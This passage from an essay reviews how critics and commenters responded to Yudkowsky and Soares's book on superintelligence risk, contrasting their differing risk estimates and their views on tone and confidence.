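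Arnold made a related complaint in *The title is reasonable*, which he gave an alternative title saying he doubted that many critics really disagreed with the book's core thesis, if they paid attention to what it was. He thinks the thesis is probably true, though he is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares. In the comments, he quoted a post in which Soares found it "weird" that AI people call him overconfident when they could be telling the world that AI development is far too dangerous and that everyone should be stopped. A reader of Transformer's review made much the same point more politely, asking the reviewer whether they disagreed with any of the arguments or only with the style.

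Drake Thomas, replying to Arnold, said that he argues about whatever his audience seems to get wrong. He defends the chance of a good outcome when writing on LessWrong, where most people already fear superintelligence, and talks about the danger with people who simply find AI exciting. But he thought the complaint was very reasonable about writing for a broad audience, which may not know what the critic takes for granted.

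Neel Nanda, another commenter, objected to the book's confidence on practical grounds. He thought that a risk above 20% was easy to defend and high enough to justify many of the book's conclusions. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to defend a figure above 98%, which is much easier to attack, and thoughtful readers might reject their whole message as a result. Critics who share the book's alarm can show these readers that they don't need to be nearly certain to be worried.

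MacAskill's review is a good example of what worried Aella and Arnold. Bensinger took it to mean that governments should more or less let companies build superintelligence. MacAskill replied that he didn't hold that view, but had some sympathy with the criticism of his tone, since many readers wouldn't know his broader views. In fact, he had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important" in the review. Bensinger said he had barely noticed the line, so a brief statement of concern may not be enough when the rest of a review is critical.

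Bentham's Bulldog was harder to misread, because he wrote that even his own estimate of 2.6% was insanely high. He compared it to the risk of being driven by a ten-year-old who had never driven before. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a critical reply, but said in its heading that Bentham's Bulldog "gets the most important part right" and described him as clearly arguing in good faith, even though his estimate was far below the book's.

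Aella's complaint hardly applies to Wildeford. His subtitle was a call for alarm, and he followed the review with his warning about nuance. Soares's version fits slightly better, because Soares wants alarmed people to call for everyone to be stopped, and Wildeford warned about the downsides of stopping. But besides the asteroid's speed, Wildeford disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely it is to hit and about the downsides of the proposed defence. A government would need to know both before deciding what to do.
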